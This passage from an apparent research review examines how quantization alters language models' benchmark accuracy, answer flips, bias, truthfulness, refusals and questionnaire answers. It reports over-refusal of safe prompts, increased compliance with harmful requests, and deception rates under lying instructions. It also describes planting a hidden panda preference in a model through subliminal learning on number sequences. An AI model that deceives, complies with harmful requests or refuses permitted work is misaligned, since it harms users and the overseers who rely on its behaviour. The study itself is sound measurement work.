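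They also found that 4-bit GPTQ beat 8-bit GPTQ at 70 billion weights, which they call a reverse trend for larger models. The 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 70B lost 8.8 points on IFEval and 13.7 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, also found that the default 8-bit GPTQ recipe damaged this model, and that adding SmoothQuant restored its accuracy. A bad 8-bit recipe therefore explains the result better than any advantage of fewer bits.

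### Long inputs and long replies

Most benchmark questions are a few sentences long. Mekala and colleagues used 9,700 test examples to study inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, enough for a novel, and replies of several hundred tokens. They tested five quantization methods on two Llama 3.1 models and three of Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models. Averaged over all models and tasks, the 8-bit methods, FP8 and GPTQ, lowered scores by less than 1 point. At 4 bits, AWQ lowered scores by 1.8 points, GPTQ by 2.7 and NF4 by 6.9.

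The losses grew with the length of the input. In one test, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in a long English text. With 8,000 tokens of text, all the quantized copies performed about as well as the original. At 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the 8-bit copies lost less than 5 points on average, but the 4-bit copies lost far more, up to 23 points on average at 128,000 tokens. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors build up in the numbers that encode each token's position, but they did not test this explanation.

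These averages combine very different results. On a version of the search task in 26 languages, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points with NF4, while Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6. The two models are almost the same size, so size alone is a poor guide to how well a model will withstand quantization. The effect also varied by language, as the 4-bit methods lowered scores by 2 to 5 points in English but by up to 14 in other widely used languages.

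Results for longer writing were less consistent. Mekala and colleagues asked the models for short stories that satisfied up to 39 conditions. The 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions met slightly more conditions than the originals, while the FP8 versions, which had done well on other tests, scored 1.8 points lower. Quantization also made the stories less coherent for every model except Qwen 2.5 72B.

Two results concern how models respond, which is closer to what a questionnaire measures. When the models wrote biographies, factual accuracy fell by about 1 to 2 points at 4 bits. Most of that loss came from replies with no checkable claims, which the benchmark counts as errors. The original Llama 3.1 70B gave such replies 29 percent of the time, and the NF4 version gave them 52 percent of the time. The accuracy score alone would not show that the quantized model had become much more likely to avoid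 the question.

The other result comes from a test in which models judge claims about novels as true or false. The original models scored about 30 percent, and guessing would give 25 percent, so quantization could not lower their accuracy much. But all the models answered "false" more often than "true", and AWQ strengthened this tendency on average, while the other methods mostly preserved it.

### Two-bit copies and reasoning

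Davidsson and Nugues (2026), in *K-Quantization and its Impact on Output Performance*, tested llama.cpp's K-quant formats on eight models at 2 to 8 bits. They lacked the computing power to run the 16-bit originals, so they used the 8-bit copies as the baseline. The losses relative to the originals may therefore be slightly larger than they report.

Scores mostly changed little down to 3 bits, but at the 2-bit setting the effect varied by model. The average score of Google's Gemma 2 9B stayed within about 2 points at every setting. Llama 3 70B fell from 55.3 to 38.8 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but hardly changed on questions about long stories. Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini stopped working, and its perplexity rose from 6.4 to 196. The "2-bit" file for Llama 3 70B is 26.4 gigabytes, or about 3 bits per weight, so these results come from milder compression than the label suggests.

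One score rose with heavier quantization. Mistral 7B answered 10.7 percent of a set of programming questions correctly at 4 bits and 19.6 percent at 2 bits. The 2-bit model is unlikely to have understood code better. A change in how it formatted its answers could produce such a gain, but Davidsson and Nugues do not investigate the cause.

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. There is less direct evidence on reasoning models. Mekala and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Li and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, that found significant losses under 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ on tasks such as long-form reasoning and multilingual work.

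Answers that depend on long reasoning are likely to change easily, because small differences build up over a long reply. An exploratory analysis in *Exact on Paper* (2026), which studies how the software that runs a model affects its answers, found that reply length predicted changed answers about as well as the answer margin did. Even older chat models changed many answers when they had to work through a problem. Dutta and colleagues gave GSM8K to the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model and a 4-bit copy. The copy scored 0.9 points higher, but 18 percent of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

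### How equal accuracy hides changed answers

Suppose an original model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. In the quantized copy, 5 of those right answers become wrong and 5 wrong answers become right. Both models have an accuracy of 70%, even though 10 answers have flipped.

Dutta and colleagues criticized accuracy as a measure in 2024 because a quantized model can score the same as the original while individual answers change. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, a 4-bit copy of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model had the same accuracy as the original to two decimal places, but 6.1 percent of its answers had changed between right and wrong.

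Their main flip count leaves out changes from one wrong option to another, which also count as answer flips in this report. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, they published enough figures to count each kind of flip separately. When they made a 4-bit copy with the bitsandbytes library, about 32 answers in every 1,000 changed from right to wrong, 24 from wrong to right, and 24 from one wrong option to another. In total, 8 percent of the answers changed, while accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

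Many flips improve the score, even though each question has three wrong options and only one right one. This is largely because the model's wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. Quantization changed 13.2 percent of the wrong answers but only 5.0 percent of the right ones. The right option was often a close second, and when a wrong answer changed, it changed to the right option about half the time, compared with the one time in three expected by chance.

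Lee and colleagues found that quantization did not always reduce accuracy more on harder tests, while Dutta and colleagues found more flips on harder tests. Both findings can be true if the additional flips go in both directions, because answers that become correct can offset those that become incorrect.

Flips also make small differences in accuracy hard to interpret. If each change between right and wrong is independent and equally likely to go either way, 100 changes typically produce a net difference of about √100, or 10 questions. On a test with 1,400 questions, the number that Davidsson and Nugues took from MMLU-Pro, that moves the score by about 0.7 percentage points in either direction. A quantized model will therefore sometimes score higher than its original by chance.

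Dutta and colleagues accept that flips that leave the score unchanged need not concern users whose task closely resembles the benchmark, because these users care about how many answers are correct. They describe flips as a warning that the quantized model behaves differently from the original, which may or may not cause visible problems on other tasks.

Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the original and quantized models' replies in 80 two-part conversations. The 70-billion-weight model's score fell from 7.4 out of 10 to between 6.8 and 7.2, depending on the quantization method. But some quantized copies of the 13-billion-weight model scored 0.3 points higher than the original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could also account for part of the 70-billion-weight model's fall. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers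 and tended to favour the more concise replies that quantized copies gave to reasoning questions. Dutta and colleagues also read the replies and found clear errors in the quantized copies' answers, although they call this reading subjective.

### Measuring changes in probability

A flip count shows whether the answer changed but not how far the probabilities moved. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this. For a multiple-choice item, it is

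KL = Σ P(option) × ln(P(option) / Q(option))

where P is the original model's probability for an option, Q is the quantized copy's, and ln is the natural logarithm. Take an item on which the original gives option A 55 percent and option B 45 percent, and the copy reverses them. The divergence is

0.55 × ln(0.55 / 0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.55) = 0.110 − 0.090 = 0.020

The same calculation for an item with a more confident answer gives a larger divergence without a flip:

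| | Original: A and B | Copy: A and B | Answer | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close item | 55% and 45% | 45% and 55% | flips to B | 0.020 |
| Confident item | 95% and 5% | 85% and 15% | stays A | 0.051 |

In the second row, the quantized model gives the same answer as the original but is noticeably less confident, which a comparison of answers alone would not show. If answers were sampled, it would choose B three times as often as the original.

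Total variation is a simpler measure. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each option. Both items in the table have a total variation of 0.10. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared the two measures on 802 copies of 19 open models, which she altered by quantizing them, deleting weights or layers, or adding random noise. She gave each copy and its original the same text and recorded whether their most probable next token differed at each position.

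The share of positions that flipped was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average total variation of 0.10 therefore means that about 10 percent of next-token choices changed, though it does not predict whether any particular choice changed.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is harder to convert into a flip rate, the share of choices that change. For small changes, the flip rate grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, multiplied by a factor that varies more than fourfold between models and texts. Plain rounding to 4 bits produced a median divergence of 0.108, which could mean that 4 to 19 percent of choices changed, given the factors that Felicio measured. Under plain rounding to 2 bits, almost every choice flipped. The varying factor is not a problem when comparing two copies of one model on the same text, and the divergence almost always ranked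 such copies correctly by flip rate. For copies of different models on different texts, it ranked 11 percent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1 percent for total variation.

Felicio also found that where the two leading tokens were close, the compression methods narrowed the gap about as often as they widened it. Dutta and colleagues saw similarly symmetric changes in the probabilities that quantized copies gave to the tokens of a Wikipedia text. Such offsetting changes help explain why average scores can look stable. Dutta and colleagues illustrated this by adding artificial noise to a model's output scores, which left its perplexity at 5.70 but reduced the share of tokens it would have predicted correctly from 61 to 22 percent.

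These measures cannot replace accuracy, because they do not show whether the changes make the model perform worse. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma 3 4B that produced the same divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate. One lowered accuracy by 33 points, and the other raised it by almost 5.

### The noise floor

Even with unchanged weights and greedy decoding, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, so adding 4 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

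Graphics processors split long sums into parts and can combine them in a different order depending on the hardware, the software and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). A model's scores can therefore shift slightly when other people's requests arrive at the same time. *Exact on Paper* credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with explaining the batch effect in 2025 and releasing code that avoids it.

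Such small shifts matter when two options are almost tied, and exact ties are fairly common. The 16-bit format Felicio used can represent typical scores only in steps of about 0.06 to 0.25. In the median case, the two highest-scoring tokens were exactly tied at 1.2 percent of positions.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measured how many answers flipped when the software was restarted and the same questions were asked again. For the decision model Clef-flash, a restart flipped no answers at 16 bits, 5 in the FP8 version and up to 20 in the 4-bit NVFP4 version. Quantization flipped more answers, 51 in FP8 and 139 in NVFP4, compared with the 16-bit version on the same software. Restart noise could therefore be about a seventh as large as the effect of 4-bit quantization.

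The noise floor can also vary from one restart to the next. Among three runs of the NVFP4 version of a second model, Clef, the second and third differed on 4 answers, but each differed from the first on 22. A researcher who compared only the last two runs would have underestimated the noise by a factor of five. Each quantized copy can also have its own noise floor, so the 16-bit model's floor is not a reliable estimate of it.

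A fair comparison also has to use the same software for both models. If the software changes along with the number of bits, its effects can cancel some flips and add others. Dutta and colleagues ran their SmoothQuant copies in different software from the other copies. This may account for part of the high flip rates of some SmoothQuant copies, such as 28.5 percent on MMLU for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 without chat training.

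Dutta and colleagues found flip rates of 4 to 14 percent on MMLU for 4-bit models. If restart noise made up a similar share of those flips as in the Clef models, quantization caused most of them, but this comparison is rough because restart noise depends on the model and the software. In their 8-bit GPTQ copy of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, only 0.26 percent of answers flipped, a difference so small that it would take repeated runs to confirm.

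The floor should also be higher for long replies. *Exact on Paper* cites Zhang and colleagues' 2025 study of speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts tokens and the full model checks them. In principle this should leave greedy output unchanged, but in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the text exactly matched the ordinary output for only 66 to 97 percent of prompts.

### Items without a right answer

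Benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether quantization has changed a model's expressed attitudes, because benchmarks measure accuracy and a questionnaire statement such as "You regularly make new friends" has no correct answer. A quantized copy could agree more strongly than the original with every statement about kindness and still have the same MMLU score. It could also lose ten points in mathematics and keep all its questionnaire answers, if the original strongly favoured each of those answers over the alternatives.

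Flip counts, Kullback–Leibler divergence and total variation compare the quantized model with the original, so they need no answer key and researchers can apply them directly to a questionnaire. However, all three ignore the order of the options. For example, a change from "Agree" to "Generally Agree" counts as one flip, the same as a change from "Agree" to "Disagree". A questionnaire study therefore also has to record how far each answer moved and in which direction.

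## Experiments on bias, truthfulness and trained-in preferences

Some experiments measure how a model treats different groups of people, whether its statements are true, which requests it refuses or which animal it names as its favourite. Unlike a flip count, these measures can show whether quantization shifts a model's behaviour in a particular direction.

### Stereotypes, fairness, toxicity and sentiment

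In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and a reasoning model from each family. They made seven quantized copies of each with AWQ, GPTQ and SmoothQuant, at 3 to 8 bits. Nine of their 13 benchmarks measure social bias based on gender, race or religion. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B and its AWQ copies.

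| Measure | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, percent correct | 63.1 | 62.0 | 64.8 | 42.6 |
| Stereotyped sentence more probable than its opposite, percent of pairs (50 is neutral) | 73.4 | 73.3 | 72.9 | 66.7 |
| Stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions (0 is neutral) | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Gap between men and women in income predictions (0 is equal) | 6.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
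| Toxic continuations, percent | 88.9 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 52.4 |
| Sentiment (−100 to +100) | 74.3 | 73.7 | 68.8 | 66.0 |

The two stereotype measures move in opposite directions. The first compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, and the heavily quantized copy gives the higher probability to the stereotyped one less often. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization made both kinds of sentence less probable, so they interpret the change as growing uncertainty rather than reduced bias. They put the reduction at no more than 5 percent, but their table shows drops of 6.7 to 10.5 points in the two Llama-based models under the harshest settings.

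The second measure comes from BBQ, a set of questions about short scenes. In the ambiguous half, the scene doesn't contain the answer, and a model should say so. The usual score is

(share of answers that pick a person) × (2 × share of those picks that fit the stereotype − 1)

Suppose a model gets 100 such questions, declines to pick anyone in 80, follows the stereotype in 12 and goes against it in 8. It scores 0.2 × (2 × 0.6 − 1) = 0.04, or 4 on the table's scale. If a quantized copy declines only 60 times and splits the other 40 answers 24 to 16, its score doubles to 8, even though the share of its picks that follow the stereotype is still 60%. A rise on BBQ can therefore mean that the copy guesses more often, that its guesses are more stereotyped, or both. The rise was far from universal. The seven copies of Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, scored between 1.6 and 3.0, against 2.2 for the original.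 When the scene did contain the answer, quantization changed the score by less than 1 point in nearly all cases.

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that quantization harms fairness. In one test, models choose which of several people should get an advantage, or decline to choose. Stronger quantization made all four models decline less often and widened the gaps between groups. The income test in the table is weaker evidence. The gap grew in 19 of the 28 quantized copies, but for Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 6.1 to 0.2 with 4-bit GPTQ and rose to 13.8 with 8-bit GPTQ. If fewer bits do more damage, the 4-bit copy should have the larger gap. The test has only 200 prompts, so a few changed answers can move the gap by several points. On a third test, which compares the probability of "yes" for people from different groups, the changes stayed below 2 points.

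Toxicity fell sharply in most of the harshly quantized copies. However, the prompts ask the model to write toxic text about a group, so a copy that follows instructions less well will also produce less of it. Marcuzzi and colleagues ruled out shorter replies as the main cause. They also had a larger model rate whether the replies were useful, and the settings that cut toxicity most (3-bit AWQ and SmoothQuant with 4-bit weights) tended to produce fewer useful ones. Toxicity differences between groups rarely changed by more than 5 points. Sentiment drifted from positive towards neutral in Llama 3.1 8B but moved by at most about 2 points in Qwen 2.5 14B.

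Marcuzzi and colleagues removed empty replies and refusals before calculating the scores, which affects several of these results. Quantization made such replies more common, so the scores for the original model and its quantized copy are based on partly different sets of questions.

### Shifts that cancel in the average

In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) made one 8-bit and four 4-bit copies of each of ten models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. They compared each copy's answers with the original's on about 85,000 questions, without excluding any. Where a question had fixed options, they took the option whose wording had the highest probability after adjusting for length, so every model gave an answer to every such question.

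After correction for the number of tests, average bias scores changed significantly in only 11.4 percent of comparisons, and increases in bias were about as common as decreases. Even where the average did not change significantly, 13 to 14 percent of individual answers flipped on BBQ and on a word-association test.

Qwen 2.5 14B's answers to the ambiguous BBQ questions show how this can happen. For each social group, Hua and colleagues report the share of answers that switched between biased and unbiased, and the difference between the shares that switched in each direction. The counts below are calculated from those percentages and cover all five copies, so 64 questions about short people give 320 comparisons and 40 about Nigerians give 200.

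| Group | Comparisons | Became biased | Became unbiased | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short people | 320 | 25 | 58 | −10.3 points |
| Nigerians | 200 | 38 | 16 | +11.0 points |
| Both together | 520 | 63 | 74 | −2.1 points |

More than a quarter of the answers switched. The model became clearly less biased about one group and more biased about the other, so the combined figure showed almost no effect from quantization.

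Averaging over models hides changes in the same way. The share of biased answers about short people fell by an average of 1.1 points across the ten models. Qwen 2.5 14B alone accounts for about 1.0 of that, and the average change in the other nine was roughly zero.

These two groups are extreme cases, since Hua and colleagues list the groups with the largest shifts in each direction. With a long list of groups and only a few dozen questions for each, some will show large shifts by chance, so repeating the test would probably find smaller shifts for these two. The changes of −14 and +18.6 points that Hua and colleagues report as the range within a single model come from different models. The first is for short people in a GPTQ copy of Qwen 2.5 14B, and the second is for men in a plainly rounded copy of Qwen 2.5 0.5B. In that copy, bias about women also rose by 17.0 points, which looks more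 like a general shift than unequal treatment.

Both bias studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Marcuzzi and colleagues saw its BBQ score nearly double at 4 bits, whereas Hua and colleagues found negligible changes in average BBQ scores across their models. This could be because Marcuzzi and colleagues let the models write an answer, while Hua and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options. By that measure, the unquantized models already gave the "unknown" option almost no probability, so quantization could hardly make them decline to answer less often.

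Hua and colleagues confirmed that quantization flips uncertain answers most often. On BBQ, 21 percent of high-uncertainty answers changed, compared with 6 percent of low-uncertainty ones. They then tested whether uncertainty causes flips by training Qwen 2.5 0.5B to give less certain answers before quantizing it. More of its answers flipped after this training, and fewer flipped in a version trained to give more certain answers. They acknowledge that the extra training may also have changed other things in the model.

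For written replies, they used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. By its labels, 21 percent of replies switched between safe and unsafe on a set of multi-turn conversations. That rate is uncertain, because a human annotator who checked the classifier on three other datasets agreed with 85 to 90 percent of the switches in single-turn conversations but only 40 to 55 percent elsewhere. The switches can also be mild. In one example, Qwen 2.5 14B is told to answer as a Malaysian and explain why older adults should have little say in policy. The original model disagrees with the premise. A copy quantized with SmoothQuant lists reasons in its favour, then says that they don't apply to all older people and recommends including every age group.

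### True statements, lies and refusals

*Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested whether quantized models are more likely to say false things. It is a separate paper from the questionnaire study by Fu, Li and colleagues. The models had to answer "True" or "False" to simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two sizes of Llama 3.1.

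| Model | Bits | Plain statements | Statements with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, original | 16 | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 96.8 | 93.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 95.1 | 91.8 |
| AQLM with PV-Tuning, one 16-bit code | 2 | 85.1 | 92.0 |
| AQLM with PV-Tuning, two 8-bit codes | 2 | 68.5 | 49.4 |
| 70 billion weights, original | 16 | 98.0 | 97.2 |
| AQLM with PV-Tuning, one 16-bit code | 2 | 97.2 | 94.8 |

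At 4 bits the losses are small. At 2 bits the result depends on the size of the model and on whether AQLM stores each group of weights as one code or two, and one copy does no better than guessing on statements with "not". Fu and colleagues write that the one-code copy fails and the two-code copy fixes the problem, but their figures show the reverse. The figures are more plausible, because AQLM's developers also found the two-code version less accurate.

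One 4-bit copy, Qwen 2.5 14B quantized with AWQ, scored 73.7 percent on pairs of statements joined by "and", down from 91.8 for the unquantized model. The GPTQ copy scored slightly higher than the unquantized model, at 93.4. A fault in this particular AWQ copy could explain the drop, as with the 405-billion-weight AWQ copy in the benchmark comparisons.

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o judged 60.1 percent of the original 8-billion-weight model's written answers true, 59.6 percent of the AWQ copy's and 59.2 percent of the GPTQ copy's. With 817 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The one-code 2-bit copy's results depended on the format of the test. It was less accurate than the original when it had to choose the single best answer from a list (31.9 percent against 38.6), but about as truthful when it wrote its own answers (59.7 percent). GPT-4o judged 44 percent of its written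 answers informative, compared with 27 percent of the original's.

The "deceptive" in the title refers to an experiment in which Fu and colleagues put a sentence such as "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies" before the question, in several wordings. These instructions often made the quantized models give false answers, while honest or neutral ones did not. The same thing happened in the 16-bit originals, so the experiment gives little reason to think that quantization makes models more likely to lie when told to.

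Refusals are a more direct test of trained-in conduct, because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), the original model complied with 14.7 percent of the harmful requests in a benchmark called SORRYBench. A copy in a 4-bit integer format complied with 19.0 percent and a 4-bit AWQ copy with 11.0 percent, so compliance moved in opposite directions at the same number of bits. All the percentages are multiples of a third of a point, which would fit a test of 300 requests. If so, the increase was 13 requests and the decrease 11, and both are hard to interpret without knowing the noise floor. The integer format had a larger effect on a test of deception, raising the rate from 42.7 to 53.7 percent, while AWQ raised it only to 45.3 percent.

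Models also sometimes refuse harmless requests. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports how often small models refused 250 safe prompts. At 4 bits, the refusal rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen 2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a slightly larger model from the same family. No model changed significantly at 8 bits. The rate over all models again barely moved, at 18.6 percent at 16 bits, 19.6 percent at 8 and 19.1 percent at 4.

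### A preference learned from numbers

Rounding a model's weights might undo its most recent training, because training a finished model further usually makes only small changes to the weights, which rounding could erase. According to *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025), one earlier study found that quantized models recovered up to 83 percent of the sensitive information that further training had made them forget.

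Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, examined the problem with a preference they had trained into the model. They used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that never mentions it. They told a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B to love pandas and had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. They kept only the outputs that were clean lists of numbers and trained two fresh copies of the model, the students, on 7,500 of them. Two control models got the same training on numbers from a copy without the panda instruction.

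They then asked each model for its favourite animal in 50 different ways and recorded the probability that the answer began with "panda". At 16 bits, the probability was 53 and 56 percent for the two students and about 17 percent for the controls. To separate the learned preference from general effects of quantization, Masud and Shefa subtracted the controls' probability from the student's and divided this difference by the same difference at 16 bits. The resulting ratio is the net strength, and a value of 1 means no change from 16 bits.

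Masud and Shefa began with HQQ at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits. At 8 bits, the preference stayed about the same. At 4 bits, the students' panda probability rose to 65 and 72 percent, and the models still gave fluent answers. At 3 bits, the students' probability fell to 13 and 8 percent, but the base model's also fell, from 17 to 3 percent, even though it had never had the training, so the preference could no longer be measured on its own. At 2 bits, the models stopped producing words. Only the 4-bit setting changed the preference while leaving the rest of the answer intact, so they concentrated on it.

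Next, they compared 4-bit HQQ with NF4. Both used groups of 64 weights and left the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into token scores, at 16 bits. The total size of the rounding errors differed by only about 4 percent. For the first student, HQQ gave a panda probability of 60.9 percent against 16.9 for the controls, so the net strength was

(60.9 − 16.9) / (53.1 − 17.3) = 44.0 / 35.8 = 1.23

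With NF4 the probabilities were 27.9 and 18.1 percent, giving a net strength of 9.8 / 35.8 = 0.27. NF4 had therefore removed nearly three quarters of the preference, while the other method had strengthened it by about a quarter.

To find out why, Masud and Shefa negated or shuffled HQQ's errors in every group of 64 weights and added the results to the 16-bit models. They treated the controls in the same way. An error here is the quantized weight minus the original one. In the first section's example, rounding 0.12, −0.47, 0.94 and −1.40 to 4 bits gave errors of 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 and 0. Negating these errors gives weights of 0.04, −0.54, 0.88 and −1.40. Shuffling them gives each weight an error that belonged to another, for instance 0.06, 0, 0.08 and 0.07. In both cases the errors are as large as before.

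| Error added | Controls, panda % | Students, panda % | Net strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| HQQ's error, unchanged | 17.5 | 65.2 and 71.6 | 1.33 and 1.40 |
| Negated | 11.8 | 44.0 and 46.5 | 0.90 and 0.90 |
| Shuffle 1 | 10.8 | 44.0 and 53.5 | 0.93 and 1.11 |
| Shuffle 2 | 16.7 | 25.9 and 25.1 | 0.26 and 0.22 |
| Shuffle 3 | 15.8 | 70.2 and 76.8 | 1.52 and 1.58 |
| Shuffle 4 | 10.2 | 28.6 and 43.5 | 0.52 and 0.86 |

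The errors are the same size in all six rows, yet the second shuffle nearly erased the preference and the third strengthened it more than HQQ had. The rows differ in which weight gets which error, and so in which input multiplies it. This pattern must therefore decide whether the preference grows or shrinks. Size still matters, because the larger errors at 3 and 2 bits damaged every model. It seems to limit how far the answers can move.

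The control experiments do not show which feature of the pattern is responsible. Negating the errors should have reversed the effect if it were a simple push in one direction. The students' panda probability did fall by 9 points, after rising by 12 and 16 with the unchanged errors, but the controls' probability also fell, and the net strength dropped only to 0.90. Random noise of the same size lowered the students' probability by 1 to 22 points in all three attempts. Four shuffles and three samples of noise are too few to estimate how often a random pattern would strengthen the preference.

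Two simpler explanations fail. Over 99 percent of the change that training had made to the weights, measured along its original direction, survived under both methods, so rounding had not erased the training. HQQ sharpened the students' answers three to four times as much as those of the models without the preference, so a general increase in certainty does not explain the result either.

Masud and Shefa also trained two students openly, on replies that mention pandas, and stopped when their panda probability reached 51 percent. These students' preference hardly depended on the quantization method. Across the HQQ and NF4 copies, their net strength ranged from 0.98 to 1.19, about a fifth as wide as the range of 0.27 to 1.40 for the students trained on numbers. Under the negated and shuffled errors, their net strength went as low as 0.64, and their overall range was about 40 percent as wide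 as that of the students trained on numbers.

Masud and Shefa call the extreme sensitivity unique to subliminal learning in their results section, but they withdraw most of this claim under limitations. The open training took 9 steps and the training on numbers took 342, so the training on numbers also changed the weights more. The sensitivity could come from either the kind of training or the size of the weight change. This affects how far the result generalises, because developers mostly train a model's manner and refusals on text that displays them, which is closer to the open training, though they train for far longer than 9 steps. The experiment covers one model, one harmless preference, two training runs per condition and the first token of a one-word answer. It shows that testing a model at 16 bits can give a badly wrong picture of a preference in its 4-bit copy. It is unknown whether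 agreeableness or a habit of refusing would vary as widely.

### Where effects grow with fewer bits

The number of changes grows as precision falls. Hua and colleagues found significant changes in 2 percent of average bias scores at 8 bits and in 9 to 13 percent at 4 bits, depending on the method. Refusals of safe prompts and the panda preference also changed little at 8 bits. SmoothQuant is an exception, because it also rounds activations in some settings. Its 8-bit copy of Qwen 2.5 14B had a toxicity rate of 30 percent, against 56 percent for the original, while 8-bit AWQ and GPTQ left the rate almost unchanged.

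The direction of change is much less consistent. Ability declines, and so does toxicity on request in most models, at least by 3 bits. Stereotyped answers increase in some models but not in others. At 4 bits, compliance with harmful requests, the panda preference and the gap in income predictions can each increase or decrease.

In Hua and colleagues' experiments, where the largest model had 14 billion weights, larger models' average bias scores were not reliably more stable than smaller models'. But even 2-bit quantization did little harm to how models with about 70 billion weights handled true and false statements. These findings are compatible, because a large model may give stable answers to factual questions and still assign similar probabilities to different answers when a question has no right answer.

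Most of these comparisons change the quantization method along with the number of bits. Fu and colleagues, for example, used AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits but AQLM at 2. Only the AWQ copies at 8, 4 and 3 bits and the HQQ sweep keep the method fixed. Under AWQ, Llama 3.1 8B gave steadily more stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions as the number of bits decreased. Under HQQ, the panda preference grew stronger at 4 bits and then collapsed at 3, so testing at only one of these settings would have been misleading about the other.

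## Validation studies of personality questionnaires for language models

A change in a model's questionnaire answers after quantization matters to users only if the answers are related to how the model behaves. Researchers have studied this relationship in language models generally, without comparing quantized copies. They have altered the tests in ways that should not affect the results, looked for response patterns such as agreeing with every statement, and compared scores with the models' behaviour in other tasks.

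### Changing the format, wording and order

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models the same 300 statements, 60 for each Big Five trait, in three formats that earlier researchers had used. The first lists lettered options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". The second lists numbered options from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all". The third lists no options, and the models are told to answer with a number from 1 to 5, where 1 means agree and 5 means disagree. The temperature was close to zero, so sampling had almost no effect on the answers. The table shows ChatGPT's average scores, including those for a version of the third format in which 5 means agree.

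| Trait | Lettered options | Numbered options | Number only | Number only, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.48 | 3.32 | 2.57 | 3.60 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.35 | 3.30 | 2.53 | 3.53 |
| Extraversion | 4.57 | 3.22 | 2.47 | 3.60 |
| Agreeableness | 3.72 | 3.08 | 2.68 | 3.22 |
| Neuroticism | 4.27 | 3.20 | 2.52 | 3.55 |

ChatGPT's extraversion score was near the top of the scale or below the middle, depending on the format. Scores for all five traits, including neuroticism, also rose and fell together. A change in how the model used the scale would explain this better than simultaneous changes in five personality traits.

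Gupta and colleagues ran 30 significance tests per model on pairs of formats and option orders. Scores differed significantly in 29 tests for ChatGPT and in 19 to 26 for the Llama models. The paper describes the option-order pairs in two ways, so these counts do not cleanly separate the effects of order and format. The average scores show the effect of order more clearly. Reversing the number-only scale raised the 7-billion-weight Llama 2's average neuroticism score from 2.43 to 4.55, whereas reversing the lettered options moved the 70-billion-weight model's average by only 0.07. According to the human studies that Gupta and colleagues cite, people's results do not depend on the order of the options.

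An average score can also hide the effect of option order. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, a 2023 paper, reversed the answer options for GPT2-XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights. The model's average openness score fell only from 3.30 to 2.95, but the standard deviation of its answers fell from 1.63 to 0.47 because it had switched from extreme answers to ones near the middle.

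Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on a much larger scale in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. Of the 71 statements they used, 44 came from a Big Five questionnaire and 27 from a test of three "dark" traits (manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness). They presented the statements one at a time in a continuing conversation, with the temperature set to 0. They shuffled the order 250 times and measured how much the answer to each statement varied.

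Larger models varied less, but the standard deviation was still above 0.3 on the five-point scale for models with over 400 billion weights. This is a moderate amount of variation for a single answer, since a statement that gets a 4 in nine orders and a 5 in a tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. The variation is smaller in a trait score, which averages about nine answers, unless the answers all shift in the same direction.

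Tosato and colleagues then had a language model write 100 rewordings of each statement, and two of the researchers checked and improved them. Rewording produced more variation than shuffling alone in the four models with more than 50 billion weights, but there was no clear difference in the 19 smaller models. Earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the smaller models less consistent and the larger ones more consistent. The larger models may have matched new answers to their earlier ones, but the experiment does not test this.

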